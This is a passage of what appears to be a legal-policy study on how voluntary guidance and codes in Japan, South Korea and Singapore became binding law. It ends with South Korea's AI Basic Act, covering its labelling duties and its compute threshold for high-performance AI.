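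In February 1993 the Supreme Court reversed that result on the damages claim. It accepted that a city may ask for donations and that many residents had supported the guideline. But the city had backed its request with a sanction that the law did not allow, had already used that sanction on another developer, and had refused to negotiate. The court held that the city had in effect tried to force the owner to pay, which was an unlawful exercise of public power. The city later settled by paying him the amount of the contribution.

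This does not obviously fit with Shinagawa, where much depended on the builder's clear refusal. The Supreme Court of Japan had also ruled earlier against a builder who did too little to object. A city had returned his application for water because his building broke the building code, and he let the matter rest for a year and a half. The court treated the return of the form as advice and awarded him nothing. Takehisa Nakagawa, whose analysis Yamamoto discusses, suggests that the court gives officials more room when they mediate between neighbours than when they ask someone to cover a shortfall in the city's budget. Another difference is that Musashino's guideline and past conduct already showed what would happen to anyone who refused, so an owner who knew this had little reason to object first.

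### What the two procedure acts added

Nine months after the Musashino ruling, Japan's parliament passed a general law on how agencies deal with the public. Japanese Law Translation's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993) has a chapter on guidance, and parts of it closely follow the case law. South Korea promulgated its act on 31 December 1996 and brought it into force on 1 January 1998, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). The Korean column below uses WIPO's text of the *Administrative Procedures Act* (1996), as in force from June 2020.

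| Subject | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Guidance must rely solely on voluntary cooperation (Art. 32(1)) | Guidance must be the minimum necessary, and officials must not "unjustly" exercise it against the recipient's will (Art. 48(1)) |
| Retaliation | Officials must not disadvantage a recipient for refusing (Art. 32(2)) | Same rule (Art. 48(2)) |
| Pending applications | Officials must not obstruct an applicant who has refused guidance by continuing it (Art. 33) | No equivalent in the guidance chapter, but agencies must not hold back or unjustly return applications (Art. 17(4)) |
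| Bluffing | Officials must not compel compliance by hinting at powers they can't or don't intend to use (Art. 34) | No equivalent |
| Written form | On request, with some exceptions (Art. 35) | On request, with some exceptions (Art. 49) |
| Guidance to many recipients | Agency normally publishes the common content (Art. 36) | Same rule (Art. 51) |
| Recipient's reply | Recipient may ask the agency to stop certain guidance (Art. 36-2) | Recipient may give an opinion on any guidance (Art. 50) |

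Article 32(2) would have forbidden MITI to cut Sumitomo's coal to punish it for refusing to reduce output. Putting requests in writing also matters, because an official who has to write down a name and a purpose may decide not to make the request, and if the official makes it anyway, the company has evidence.

All of these duties fall on officials. Neither act obliges a company to follow guidance, so a Japanese company asked to test a product in 1995 had no more duty to do so than in 1990. On Abbott and colleagues' scale of obligation, precision and delegation, the rules on how officials give guidance moved up, but the guidance itself did not. If anything, codification made refusal safer, because the right to refuse was now written into a statute.

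Japan's act also has large exemptions. Article 3(3) takes guidance by local governments out of the chapter entirely, and that was the kind at issue in both Shinagawa and Musashino. Yamamoto writes that Musashino's refusal of water would today clearly violate Article 32(2), but this can only be right where a city has adopted a similar rule of its own. (The act does apply to local decisions on applications under national statutes, so a city official who receives an application for building confirmation must begin reviewing it without delay.)

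A second exemption, in Article 3(1)(xiv), covers guidance whose express purpose is to collect information an agency needs for its work. Requests for information are a large part of what a safety regulator does. If a ministry used the guidance power in Japan's AI statute to ask a developer about an accident, the rules on voluntariness and written form would probably not apply.

### The right to ask for guidance to stop, or to start

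Japanese Law Translation's version of the act, as amended by Act No. 70 of 2014, contains two further articles. One of them, Article 36-2, lets a recipient who thinks that guidance does not meet the requirements of the statute behind it ask the agency in writing to stop. The agency must investigate as necessary, and if the recipient is right, it must stop the guidance or take other action. A recipient can't make this request if the agency has already given it a chance to explain itself.

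Article 36-3, by contrast, lets anyone who believes that a company is breaking the law ask the agency to issue an order or give guidance to correct it. The agency must again investigate as necessary and act if it finds that action is needed. The person asking doesn't have to be a victim or a competitor. Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation relies on third parties to keep regulators honest, and this article gives them at least a formal way to request action.

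Both articles apply only to guidance that has a basis in a statute and aims to correct a breach of law. MITI's request to the steelmakers would have met neither condition. A company that ignores a voluntary guideline breaks no law, so a member of the public can't use Article 36-3 to complain about it. If legislators later turn part of the guideline into a legal duty, Article 36-3 starts to apply to that part, though the wording of the new statute wouldn't show this.

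### Korea's test for guidance that has become an order

In 2003 South Korea's Constitutional Court considered requests from the education minister that university presidents amend their universities' rules. People can bring a constitutional complaint only against an exercise of public power, and a mere recommendation normally doesn't count. The court agreed that the requests were a form of administrative guidance. But the law provided for adverse measures against universities that did not comply, so the presidents were practically obliged to comply. The court held that the requests were regulatory and binding enough to go beyond mere guidance, and were therefore open to constitutional review.

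In Musashino, the Japanese court relied heavily on the fact that the city had no right to cut off the water. The Korean court could treat guidance as public power even though the sanctions behind it were lawful. But the Korean test only determines whether a court will hear the complaint, and guidance that meets it may still be lawful.

The Korean approach could matter for the AI Basic Act, under which the minister recommends the details of human oversight. If the ministry began issuing corrective orders to companies that ignored its recommendations, those companies could argue that the recommendations themselves were reviewable.

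### Bargaining or coercion

John Haley, an American scholar of Japanese law, argues in *Authority without Power* (1991) that Japanese officials used guidance because their formal powers were weak. Without the means to compel, they had to negotiate, and companies won concessions in return for cooperating. In *Judicial Review of Administrative Guidance* (1984), Michael Young argues that courts in construction disputes let officials delay a permit to get builders and neighbours to negotiate, but intervened when the process stopped being a fair negotiation.

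Shinagawa fits Young's account well, although the Supreme Court decided the case a year after that account. The neighbours got money, the company got its certificate for the plans it had submitted, and the court stepped in once the company was no longer willing to follow the guidance. Even Sumitomo's case partly fits Haley's account, since MITI used coal as a threat because it had no direct power over steel output.

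Critics see the same facts as coercion without accountability. Parliament had not given MITI its powers over imports for the purpose of setting steel quotas. Japanese courts normally annul only formal decisions, and guidance usually isn't one, so a company that gives in can at best hope for damages years later. The Musashino owner paid in 1977 and did not win in court until 1993. Kinoshita, another scholar whom Yamamoto cites, called that judgment a warning about how casually cities governed by guideline.

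Yamamoto takes a third position, that guidance can never be unlawful because the recipient can always refuse. On this view, the owner should have refused to donate and then sued if the city held up his building. The argument is legally consistent, but the construction company in Musashino did almost exactly that. It got a court order for water and still ended up paying the equivalent of the full contribution.

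The bargaining account is better when the recipient can wait and the agency wants something it can't get alone. But Musashino charged a fixed price with no discounts and controlled the water, so the owner seems to have had nothing to bargain with.

### Whether the 1993 act changed practice

There is little evidence either way. Counting guidance before and after the act would be hard because officials gave much of it orally and recipients who complied rarely sued.

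Court cases show that the line between advice and compulsion stayed much the same. In *Case to seek damages* (1997), the Supreme Court of Japan considered "opinions for improvement" that the education minister gave to applicants seeking approval for school textbooks. The court regarded them as mere advice, and in principle lawful even if they were wrong, because the minister had not made approval depend on them. It had applied the same test to Musashino's requests for donations and found that they went beyond advice.

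Requests for large contributions continued. In April 2002 Koto, a ward of Tokyo, issued a guideline on apartment blocks under which it sought ¥555 million from one developer towards public facilities. The company exchanged a memorandum with the ward and paid about ¥256 million, then stopped. Residents sued to establish that the ward was acting unlawfully by not claiming the remaining ¥299 million. The court dismissed their suit, according to the judgment on the Courts of Japan website. A single case can't show how common such requests were, and the guideline, being local, fell outside the 1993 act. Still, Koto did not pursue the developer for the balance, whereas Musashino in the 1970s did not grant anyone even a deferral.

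Even a clear decline in the old methods would be hard to credit to the act. Yamamoto expects officials to withhold building confirmation less often in future because builders can now get it from designated private inspection bodies. Regardless of the rules on guidance, an official who no longer controls the certificate has much less to bargain with.

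## Earlier voluntary codes that became statutes in Japan, Korea and Singapore

Under the administrative procedure acts of the 1990s, companies in Japan and South Korea could still refuse administrative guidance. But legislators turned soft rules into legal duties on sex discrimination in Japanese workplaces, the odds of winning items in Korean video games, and fair employment in Singapore. Researchers have measured some results of the Japanese and Korean changes. Singapore has passed its statute but not yet brought it into force.

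### Japan's duty to treat women equally

Until 1985, Japanese employment statutes prohibited sex discrimination only in pay. Courts had added some protection by applying the Civil Code's general rule on public policy, for example against companies that made women leave their jobs when they married. Japan then needed a broader law to ratify the United Nations' 1979 convention on discrimination against women.

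Japan's parliament passed the Equal Employment Opportunity Act in 1985, and it took effect in April 1986. It prohibited discrimination in dismissal, retirement, fringe benefits and some training. In recruitment, assignment and promotion, employers only had to make efforts to treat women equally. This soft rule, a duty to endeavour, was part of the statute rather than a separate code, so it is a close precedent for the weaker duties in the Japanese and Korean AI acts.

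In *The Impact of the Equal Employment Opportunity Act in Japan* (Japan Labor Review, 2013), the labour lawyer Shozo Yamada gives the official reasons for this split. Companies recruited and promoted people expecting them to stay a long time, and women on average left sooner, so the government wanted to move gradually. Yamada objects that judging individual women by the average for women is the kind of discrimination the act was supposed to end.

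The ban on unequal dismissal and retirement mostly confirmed what courts had already decided. Recruitment and promotion were less settled, and requiring equality there would have cost companies more because they would have had to change their whole personnel system. The split therefore fits both the theory that familiar rules become binding first and the theory that rules that cost companies little do.

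A 1997 revision replaced the duty to make efforts with a prohibition from 1 April 1999. Women at Nomura Securities had challenged a system that put men on a managerial track and women in clerical work. In 2002 the Tokyo District Court held that the system was unlawful from 1 April 1999 but had not violated the act before then. The company's practice had stayed the same, so the different result came from the change in the duty's wording.

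The earlier wording still had some legal weight. In a 2007 case against the oil company Showa Shell, the Tokyo High Court held that an employer acted against the spirit of the 1985 act if it made no effort at all and deliberately kept treating women unequally. A court could consider this when deciding whether the employer had committed a tort. The ruling came 21 years after the act took effect. By the same reasoning, a company that ignored a duty to endeavour in an AI statute might be held liable if somebody was harmed, though one that had made a modest effort would probably be safe.

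### Effects on women's employment

Yukiko Abe, an economist at Hokkaido University, compared women who entered the labour market before and after the act. She used a government employment survey covering 1982 to 2007, grouped women by education and five-year birth cohort, and calculated the share of each group that held regular jobs, the standard full-time positions in Japanese companies.

In *The Equal Employment Opportunity Law and labor force behavior of women*, Abe (2011) found that among university graduates under 40, the share in regular jobs was higher for women who started work after the act. It was hardly higher once they reached their forties, and women with less education saw no similar rise. Even among graduates, the increase disappeared when Abe separated married women from single women. Graduates after the act married later or were less likely to marry, and single women were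 much more likely to have regular jobs.

Suppose 60 per cent of single women graduates and 20 per cent of married ones have regular jobs. If the single share rises from 30 to 50 per cent, the overall share with regular jobs rises from 32 to 40 per cent, even though neither group has become more likely to have one.

This doesn't prove that the act had no effect. Better career prospects may be one reason women married later. If so, analyzing married and single women separately hides part of the law's effect. A study by Linda Edwards and Tadashi Sakai, which Abe cites, gives some support to this explanation. It found that women who chose their education after the act were more likely to go to four-year universities and less likely to marry before 30. Married women's regular employment also rose significantly in Tokyo, though not nationwide.

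However, the act applied to the whole country at once, so there is no unaffected comparison group. Over the same decades, the country also had a long recession, more service jobs and far more part-time work. Abe plots the changes as curves and does not estimate the act's effect as a single number. She concludes that it did not increase the number of women who had both a family and a career, and attributes this mainly to the cost of childcare and long commutes.

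The evidence on pay is also mixed. Women's wages and length of service rose relative to men's, but mainly among less-educated women over 40. Young women graduates, who had gained regular jobs, did not gain in relative pay. Researchers disagree about the cause. In one study, most of the narrowing from 1986 to 1994 was unexplained, while another attributed the narrowing from 1990 to 2000 to women staying longer with their employers.

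None of these comparisons isolates the effect of replacing a duty to make efforts with a prohibition. Abe divides women by whether they started work before or after 1986, and her data end eight years after the prohibition began. Her results are therefore better evidence of what happened when a fairly soft law was introduced than of what changed when it became stricter.

### Separate career tracks

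Around the time of the act, large Japanese companies began to divide new recruits into two tracks. The main track (*sogo-shoku*) led to management and usually required employees to accept transfers around the country. The support track (*ippan-shoku*) did not lead to management or involve such transfers. Both were formally open to men and women. Between 1995 and 2000, 40 to 50 per cent of enterprises with at least 1,000 employees used this system, according to Akira Wakisaka in the same issue of Japan Labor Review.

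The tracks look like a good example of legal endogeneity, in which companies build structures that come to count as compliance. An employer could stop sorting recruits by sex and sort them by willingness to move, with much the same result. But about half the companies that had introduced tracks cited the act as a reason, and more than half cited other reasons, such as making better use of women. Wakisaka thinks the tracks were partly an attempt to stop judging women by averages, because a woman who planned a long career could now say so. Their one serious flaw was that many women changed their plans after joining.

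Wakisaka also found signs of change while the duty was still only to make efforts. In surveys of women graduates, 37 per cent in 1991 and 56 per cent in 1995 said their workplace had neither a custom of women resigning on marriage or childbirth nor an atmosphere that made it hard to stay. Employers' answers showed more equal deployment between 1989 and 1998 but no progress in training, where the act already prohibited some discrimination. However, personnel managers may have given the official line, and companies needed staff during the boom of the late 1980s.

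A smaller provision of the 1985 act, which asked employers to make efforts to rehire women who had left to have children, is a clearer test of a duty to endeavour. Fewer than 10 per cent of employers had a rehiring scheme by 1985. The share rose to 17 per cent by 1988 and then stayed near 20 per cent through the 1990s. Government encouragement seems to have persuaded some employers quickly and had little effect on the rest.

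Another revision closed the loophole in the tracks. From 2007, the act prohibited some indirect discrimination, meaning conditions that appear neutral but in practice disadvantage one sex. A government panel had listed seven examples, but the ministry's ordinance covered three, including a requirement to accept nationwide transfers as a condition of joining the main track. Yamada knew of no other country that limited the concept to a fixed list.

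### The odds of Korean loot boxes

A loot box is an item in a video game that a player buys without knowing what is inside. Critics compare it to gambling, and one common response is to make companies publish the odds of getting each reward. *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) reports that South Korea's games industry introduced odds disclosure as self-regulation in February 2017. The industry's regulator reported compliance above 90 per cent and published a monthly list of games that didn't comply. The American game *Dota 2* stayed on it for more than five years.

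In 2020 the government proposed a statutory duty to disclose odds. Companies objected that this would be "reverse discrimination" against domestic firms, as Bu reported in *Mandatory Display of Probability-Based Items Proposed... Game Industry Calls It "Reverse Discrimination"*. A first bill stalled. After players held mass protests over manipulated odds, a March 2023 amendment required companies to disclose the odds from 22 March 2024.

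The statutory version was much more detailed. Companies have to give the odds of every individual item, say whether a box is on sale only for a limited time, explain any guarantee of a prize after a certain number of purchases, and mention loot boxes in their advertisements. The smallest companies are exempt. If a company fails to disclose, the culture minister first issues a corrective order. The company faces punishment only if it ignores the order, with a maximum of two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won (about $14,500). Korea's AI act also relies on corrective orders and a low maximum fine.

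Guidance issued under the law has narrowed it in at least one way. The Game Rating and Administration Committee, the public body that checks compliance, treats loot boxes found in a dungeon as free if players can enter a few times a day without paying and then pay for further attempts. The company therefore doesn't have to disclose the odds for those boxes, even to players who paid to enter. Xiao and Park call this illogical and warn that it encourages companies to make their loot boxes more complicated.

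### Counting who discloses

Leon Xiao and Solip Park sampled the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in South Korea on the day the law took effect. They played each for up to an hour, stopped at the first paid loot box, and looked for its odds on or through the purchase screen. Ninety games had loot boxes, and 76 of them (84.4 per cent) disclosed the odds.

Only 31 games, or 34.4 per cent of those with loot boxes, disclosed the odds prominently, meaning automatically or through a button that mentioned probabilities. In the largest group of games, players had to guess that a small question mark or similar symbol led to the odds. Fifty-four games gave the odds for each individual item. Of the 47 games that mentioned a guaranteed prize, 12 gave all the required details.

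Similar counts exist for three other countries, including Britain, in *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023), and China, in *Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues).

| Country and date | Rule | Share of games with loot boxes that disclosed odds |
|---|---|---|
| China, mid-2020 | Legal duty since 2017 | 95.6% |
| South Korea, March–April 2024 | Legal duty, newly in force | 84.4% |
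| Britain, mid-2021 | Industry self-regulation | 64.0% |
| Netherlands, mid-2024 | General consumer law, little enforced | 34.9% |

The pattern suggests that specific, enforced laws work better, but it overstates the gap between the Netherlands and South Korea because the Dutch sample had far more simulated casino games. Without those games, the disclosure rates were 48.4 per cent in the Netherlands and 85.1 per cent in South Korea. The counts also cover only the first loot box in each game, and closer studies in China and Britain found that companies often omitted the odds for less obvious loot boxes.

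It is harder to establish whether the law improved disclosure within South Korea, because nobody made an independent count before it took effect. Reported compliance fell from over 90 per cent under self-regulation to 84.4 per cent under the statute, more likely because the industry's own regulator had counted generously, or looked only at the most obvious loot boxes, than because disclosure got worse. The Korean study also took place in the law's first weeks, before enforcement could have had much effect.

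### Enforcement of the odds rules

In its first 100 days of enforcement, the Korean committee checked 1,255 cases and asked for corrections in 266. Companies had corrected 185 of these by the time the committee reported. The culture ministry issued formal orders in five others, all involving overseas companies, and none of those companies had yet complied. The domestic industry's complaint of reverse discrimination had some basis, because Korean penalties were hard to apply abroad.

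Removing a game from the Korean market has been a stronger threat than the fine. *'출범 3개월' 게임위 확률형 피해구제센터…609건 피해 접수* (문, 2026) reported that 12 games had left the market over the disclosure rules by June 2026. The South Korean government's games committee described another case that October. The operator of an overseas game had ignored six requests. It replied on 9 October, less than three weeks before the end of a procedure after which the committee planned to restrict the game. By 16 October it had corrected everything. This is how Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid should work, with polite requests succeeding once a serious sanction is close.

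The system depends heavily on staffing. The committee made only 128 checks in January 2025, while it was replacing temporary inspectors, but averaged about 1,280 a month from February to November. In October 2026 it had 18 inspectors for 24 posts, according to *불법 환전 재발·해외 게임사 관리 사각지대* (곽, 2026).

A later amendment shows that companies can meet a formal requirement and still break other rules. Since October 2025, larger overseas companies have had to appoint a domestic agent to deal with the authorities and players. 곽 reported that all 81 companies under this duty had done so by October 2026. Yet when the committee inspected games from companies with agents, it found numerous violations, including missing odds, according to the law firm LIN (2026). The duty also applied to only 40 of the 277 overseas companies that the committee had asked to make corrections over three years, because the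 rest were too small.

It is easy to check whether a game displays its odds, but much harder to check whether they are true. Researchers who play a game for an hour can't detect false odds. The Korea Fair Trade Commission drew on internal company documents when it investigated the game company Nexon, which it fined 11.6 billion won (about $8.9 million) in January 2024 for misleading players about odds in *MapleStory*. Nearly half of the complaints to the games committee in the first 100 days alleged false or manipulated odds, more than alleged missing ones.

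Since August 2025, players have been able to seek treble damages, with a reversed burden of proof, according to Yoon & Yang's *Punitive Damages and Other Special Legal Provisions for Litigation* (2025). Shin & Kim's *South Korea is Expected to Tighten its Loot Box Probability Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that one large Korean company has since offered full refunds because it had advertised odds of "X or less" for items whose actual odds were set at "less than X". Offering refunds over such a tiny discrepancy is a real change in conduct, though pressure from the president and the Fair Trade Commission may have mattered as much as the new right to sue.

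Advertising has received less attention, and compliance is very low. *Widespread illegal video game advertising in the UK and South Korea* (2025) found that only 7.6 per cent of social media advertisements for popular games with loot boxes disclosed the loot boxes to South Korean users, and only 4.2 per cent did so prominently enough to comply.

South Korea made disclosure of the odds compulsory before anyone had tested whether it protected players, and it is still unclear whether it does. In a survey of Chinese players cited by Xiao and Park, most of those who had seen the odds reported no change in their purchases. About 20 per cent reported spending less, and about 10 per cent reported spending more.

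### Singapore's fair employment guidelines

Singapore's Tripartite Guidelines on Fair Employment Practices date from 2007. They ask employers to decide on merit, not personal characteristics (Tripartite Alliance Limited, *Are You Ready for the Workplace Fairness Act?*, 2026). If an employer ignored them, the manpower ministry could restrict its permits to hire foreign workers, according to a guide by Pocock for an employment-services site. This sanction was much like those behind Japanese administrative guidance.

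In 2021 the government announced that it would put the guidelines into law. Parliament passed the first of two bills in January 2025. That statute, the *Workplace Fairness Act 2025* (Singapore Government Gazette, 2025), replaces the open principle of merit with eleven protected characteristics: age, nationality, sex, marital status, pregnancy, caregiving responsibilities, race, religion, language ability, disability and mental health conditions. It expressly excludes sexual orientation and gender identity from the meaning of "sex".

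The act does not apply to employers with fewer than 25 employees, with one exception on hiring foreigners. It also excludes domestic workers, seafarers and people who work through platforms such as delivery apps. Employers may prefer citizens and permanent residents over foreigners, and may consider a characteristic if the job genuinely requires it. A small company that rejects someone for being pregnant, or a large one that rejects someone for being gay, goes against the guidelines' principle but does not break the statute.

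The act gives those it does cover much stronger remedies. Officials can issue penalties and directions, and a court can order a company to pay up to S$50,000 for a first serious breach and S$250,000 for later ones. A second bill, passed in November 2025, lets employees bring their own civil claims for discrimination (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore Workplace Fairness Act second bill passed*, 2025).

One provision is particularly open to box-ticking. Employers must develop a process under which they commit in writing to investigate grievances, review them, tell the employee the outcome and keep records. Section 29 makes it a breach to have no such process, or not to tell employees about it. It doesn't list failing to follow the process as a breach, though the minister can add breaches by regulation. An employer could therefore write an excellent procedure, send it to all staff and ignore the first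 complaint without breaching these two rules. (It would still breach the act if it punished the employee for complaining.)

The act should take effect by the end of 2027, so no one can measure its effects yet. *Is Singapore ready for inclusive workplaces?* (Low, 2026) reports that the head of a human resources institute doesn't think the country is ready for them. In November 2025, Tan See Leng, the manpower minister, gave three reasons for the delay: employers needed to review their procedures, workers needed to learn what counted as a valid claim, and mediators needed training (Human Resources Online, 2025).

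### How the rules hardened

| Rule | Soft version | Binding version | Interval | Left outside the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal recruitment, assignment and promotion in Japan | April 1986 | April 1999 | 13 years | Indirect discrimination until 2007, and most forms of it afterwards |
| Loot-box odds in South Korea | February 2017 | March 2024 | 7 years | The smallest companies; some rewards reached with paid tickets |
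| Fair employment in Singapore | 2007 | Expected by end of 2027 | About 20 years | Most duties for employers with fewer than 25 staff; sexual orientation and gender identity |

South Korea's AI act took effect five years after the ethics standards, a shorter gap than for any of these earlier codes. Officials and companies therefore had less time to learn which parts of the voluntary text were workable.

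Japan needed a law to ratify a treaty, and Korean legislators acted after players protested. Neither event had much to do with whether the voluntary rules had matured. The Korean case fits Maxwell and colleagues' model of self-regulation quite well. Korea had no law for several years while the industry ran its voluntary scheme, and the law came once enough players were angry to make a campaign easy. The case also shows that model's weakness, since some companies broke the voluntary rules.

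Each of the three legislatures strengthened a rule for a defined group and left others outside it. Officials in Japan and Korea then added limits that do not appear in the statutes, Japan through the ordinance on indirect discrimination and Korea through the advice on dungeon tickets.

Behaviour changed in some cases. Korean and foreign games companies made most of the corrections the committee asked for in the first 100 days, and Nomura's career system became unlawful. But compliance can rise without progress towards the law's purpose. Japan gave parents a right to childcare leave from 1992, and the share of new mothers who took it rose from 49.1 per cent in 1996 to 83.7 per cent in 2010. Yet Wakisaka found no change in the proportion of women who kept working after marriage or childbirth. Apparently, many of those who took leave would have stayed in work without it.

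### Why AI may be different

Loot-box odds are unusually easy to check because the duty applies to a visible part of a product that anyone can download, and players who have spent hundreds of hours on a game often notice when something is wrong. Labels on AI-generated content are similar, so the Korean results are a reasonable guide to them. Many companies would probably comply, fewer would make the label easy to see, and advertisements would need separate checks. Testing before release is harder to check because it happens inside the company, and users can't tell from the finished system whether the tests were thorough.

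Employment discrimination is harder to observe, but rejected applicants at least know they were rejected, and governments have decades of statistics on jobs and wages. Even so, Yamada considers discrimination in recruitment extremely difficult for applicants to prove, because companies don't reveal their criteria. Someone refused a loan may not even know that the lender used AI in the decision. A 25-year comparison like Abe's would also be hard to make for AI, since the systems in use at the end would have little in common with those at the start.

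Rules against rare, severe failures are also harder to evaluate. The Korean committee can count missing odds every month and see whether the number falls. But if a safety rule is meant to prevent an accident that might happen once in ten years, several years without one wouldn't show whether the rule worked. Nexon also knew the real odds in its own game, so investigators could find them in its documents. An AI developer may not know that its system is dangerous, in which case investigators won't find the danger in its documents.

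## South Korea: from ethics standards to the AI Basic Act

Before the AI Basic Act, South Korea had two voluntary texts on AI safety, the 2020 ethics standards and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. The commitments applied only to companies building the most advanced models. The act overlaps with both texts, but most of its safety duties apply to far fewer systems than the ethics standards did. Its strictest duties may not have applied to any system when the act took effect.

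### What the voluntary texts asked for

The 2020 standards rest on three principles: human dignity, the common good of society, and the fitness of technology for its purpose. Their ten requirements concern human rights, privacy, diversity, prevention of harm, public benefit, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency. Many of these only call on people to "strive", but a few are more direct: nobody should use AI to harm people, and suppliers should tell users beforehand that a product uses AI and what risks that may involve. The standards also call for clear lines of responsibility between developers, service providers and users. They don't call for record-keeping, accident reports or outside testing.

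The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of the AI summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and two Korean firms, Naver and Samsung Electronics. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. Each company would also decide what level of severe risk was intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that level, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. If it couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. The commitment on outside evaluation is weaker, since companies need only consider it "as appropriate".

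It is unclear whether the commitments influenced the statute. Park links Article 32, on high-performance AI, to governments' declarations at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, not to what the companies signed. The commitments are still useful for comparison because they show what the leading developers had already agreed to do.

### How nineteen bills became one

The ministry had one of its agencies draft an AI law but let members of the National Assembly introduce the bills. Korean ministries often do this, according to Park, because a government bill must first go through public notice and a regulatory impact assessment. The first bill appeared in July 2021. In February 2023 a subcommittee approved a merged version, which included the principle "allow first, regulate later". Civic groups objected, and that August the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle and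 adding a human rights impact assessment. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024.

Members of the next Assembly introduced nineteen bills. Shin & Kim counted five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two sponsored jointly. A committee merged them on 26 November 2024 and changed "high-risk AI" to "high-impact AI". The final text omitted both "allow first, regulate later" and the list of prohibited uses that civic groups wanted. It included the impact assessment, but only as a duty to try to carry one out. On 17 December the chairman of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee said the Assembly should pass the bill first and fix anything incomplete by amendment. The Assembly passed it on 26 December, during the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* says the bill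 had "overwhelming bipartisan support".

This history doesn't fit well with the theory that voluntary rules become law once people have learned how to apply them. The parties had not settled how to regulate AI. According to Park, the ministry wanted a law quickly and put industrial promotion and regulation in one bill so that each side would get something. The ministry made many of the difficult choices after the vote, through the decree and guidelines.

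The impact assessment also comes more directly from the commission than from the 2020 standards. The standards mentioned human rights, but the commission specifically asked for an impact assessment sixteen months before the vote.

### Who owes duties to whom

The government issued the enforcement decree on 21 January 2026, the day before the act took effect, and the ministry published guidelines alongside it. The guidelines cover how to identify high-impact AI, what its suppliers must do, transparency, safety and impact assessment. In them, the ministry also answers a basic question that the statute left unclear.

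The act regulates "AI business operators", meaning developers and companies that provide products or services using someone else's AI. It protects "users", meaning those who receive the product or service. Park gives the example of a developer that makes hiring software, a reseller that supplies it, a company that uses it to choose staff, and a job applicant. The hiring company has duties towards the applicant under the EU's AI Act, but under the Korean guidelines it is itself the user. The developer and reseller therefore have to inform and protect the company, and the scheme barely covers the applicant.

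Part of this comes from the statute, which says "users" where the EU act protects anyone affected. But the statute could also have covered the hiring company as a business that uses AI, and Park thinks this is the more natural reading. The ministry chose the narrower one because it worried about burdening companies in every industry. (The guidelines do recommend some attention to affected people, which Park considers a further source of confusion.)

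### Notices and labels

Article 31 contains the act's broadest duties. A company that offers a product using generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that it does so, and must indicate when generative AI has produced an output. The advance notice closely resembles the transparency requirement of 2020, except that the article doesn't require companies to warn users about risks.

The decree makes the notice easy to give. A company can put it on the packaging, in a manual, on the screen or in the terms of use. A company need not give notice if the use of AI is obvious, for example from the product's name, or if it uses the AI only for internal business. Park doubts that such a general disclosure satisfies a statute that requires prior notice to users. If it does, a company can comply by adding a sentence to its terms of use, which few users read.

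The labelling rules are more demanding, and depend on where the output goes:

- If people view the output only inside the service, a logo or a line of text on the screen is enough.
- If they can download or share it, the output itself needs a mark. The mark can be machine-readable, such as metadata, but the company must then also tell the user once in a form people can perceive.
- If it is sound, an image or video that people could easily mistake for the real thing, they must be able to perceive the mark. For video, Eichen, in *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, reports that the guidelines require a logo throughout the clip. Artistic works can carry a less intrusive notice.

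The ministry loosened some requirements at this stage, but it also added a requirement that machine-readable marks come with a notice people can perceive, after the chair of the Assembly's science committee told it to.

Digital Today reports that the ministry regards watermarks as a minimum safeguard against deepfakes. But they are easy to crop out, and the act doesn't apply to the private users who make most deepfakes. Seungmin Helen Lee, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Stimson Center, 2026), gives the example of xAI's model Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos of people into sexually explicit ones. The act would have required a label on those images but would not have stopped Grok from making them. Other Korean laws punish people who make or view such images.

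### The threshold for high-performance AI

Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOPs, a threshold set by the decree. The decree adds two conditions, so a system is covered only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses risks that could broadly and seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights. Some accounts give the threshold in operations "per second", which measures a computer's speed, but the act counts the total operations used in training.

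For most language models, a developer can estimate this total with a simple formula:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the small pieces of text it trains on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

| Invented model | Parameters | Tokens | Computation | Reaches 10²⁶? |
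|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| B | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Model A is at about a third of the Korean threshold. Both models exceed the 10²⁵ FLOPs threshold that the EU uses in its rules for the most capable models.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so counting all of them can overstate the total. If model B used only 100 billion per token, its total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, far below the threshold. A developer can also calculate the total from its hardware. If it trains a model for 90 days on 40,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second but averaging 40 per cent of that, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁶, the same as model B's original total. The draft safety guidelines allowed both kinds of calculation, as well as statistical estimates, according to Baker Botts.

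### Which models qualify

No Korean model had reached 10²⁶ FLOPs when Park wrote in early 2026. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put two American models above that level, xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶. Yet on the day the act took effect, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that the government believed no existing model in Korea or abroad met the criteria.

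Both can be true if the government thought these models did not meet one of the other two conditions. GPT-4.5 was nearly a year old and perhaps no longer state of the art. The government must have doubted either the estimate for Grok 4 or the seriousness of its risk. Its view applied to the models of January 2026 and could change with a more capable model, even if the rules stayed the same.

The extra conditions matter more than the computation threshold. Article 32 mentions only computation and leaves the decree to set the standard, so on a plain reading it would have covered any system above the threshold. The decree replaced a test that an outsider could roughly check with one that depends on judgement, and the developer makes that judgement first. This made the rule narrower and, on Abbott and colleagues' scale, less precise.

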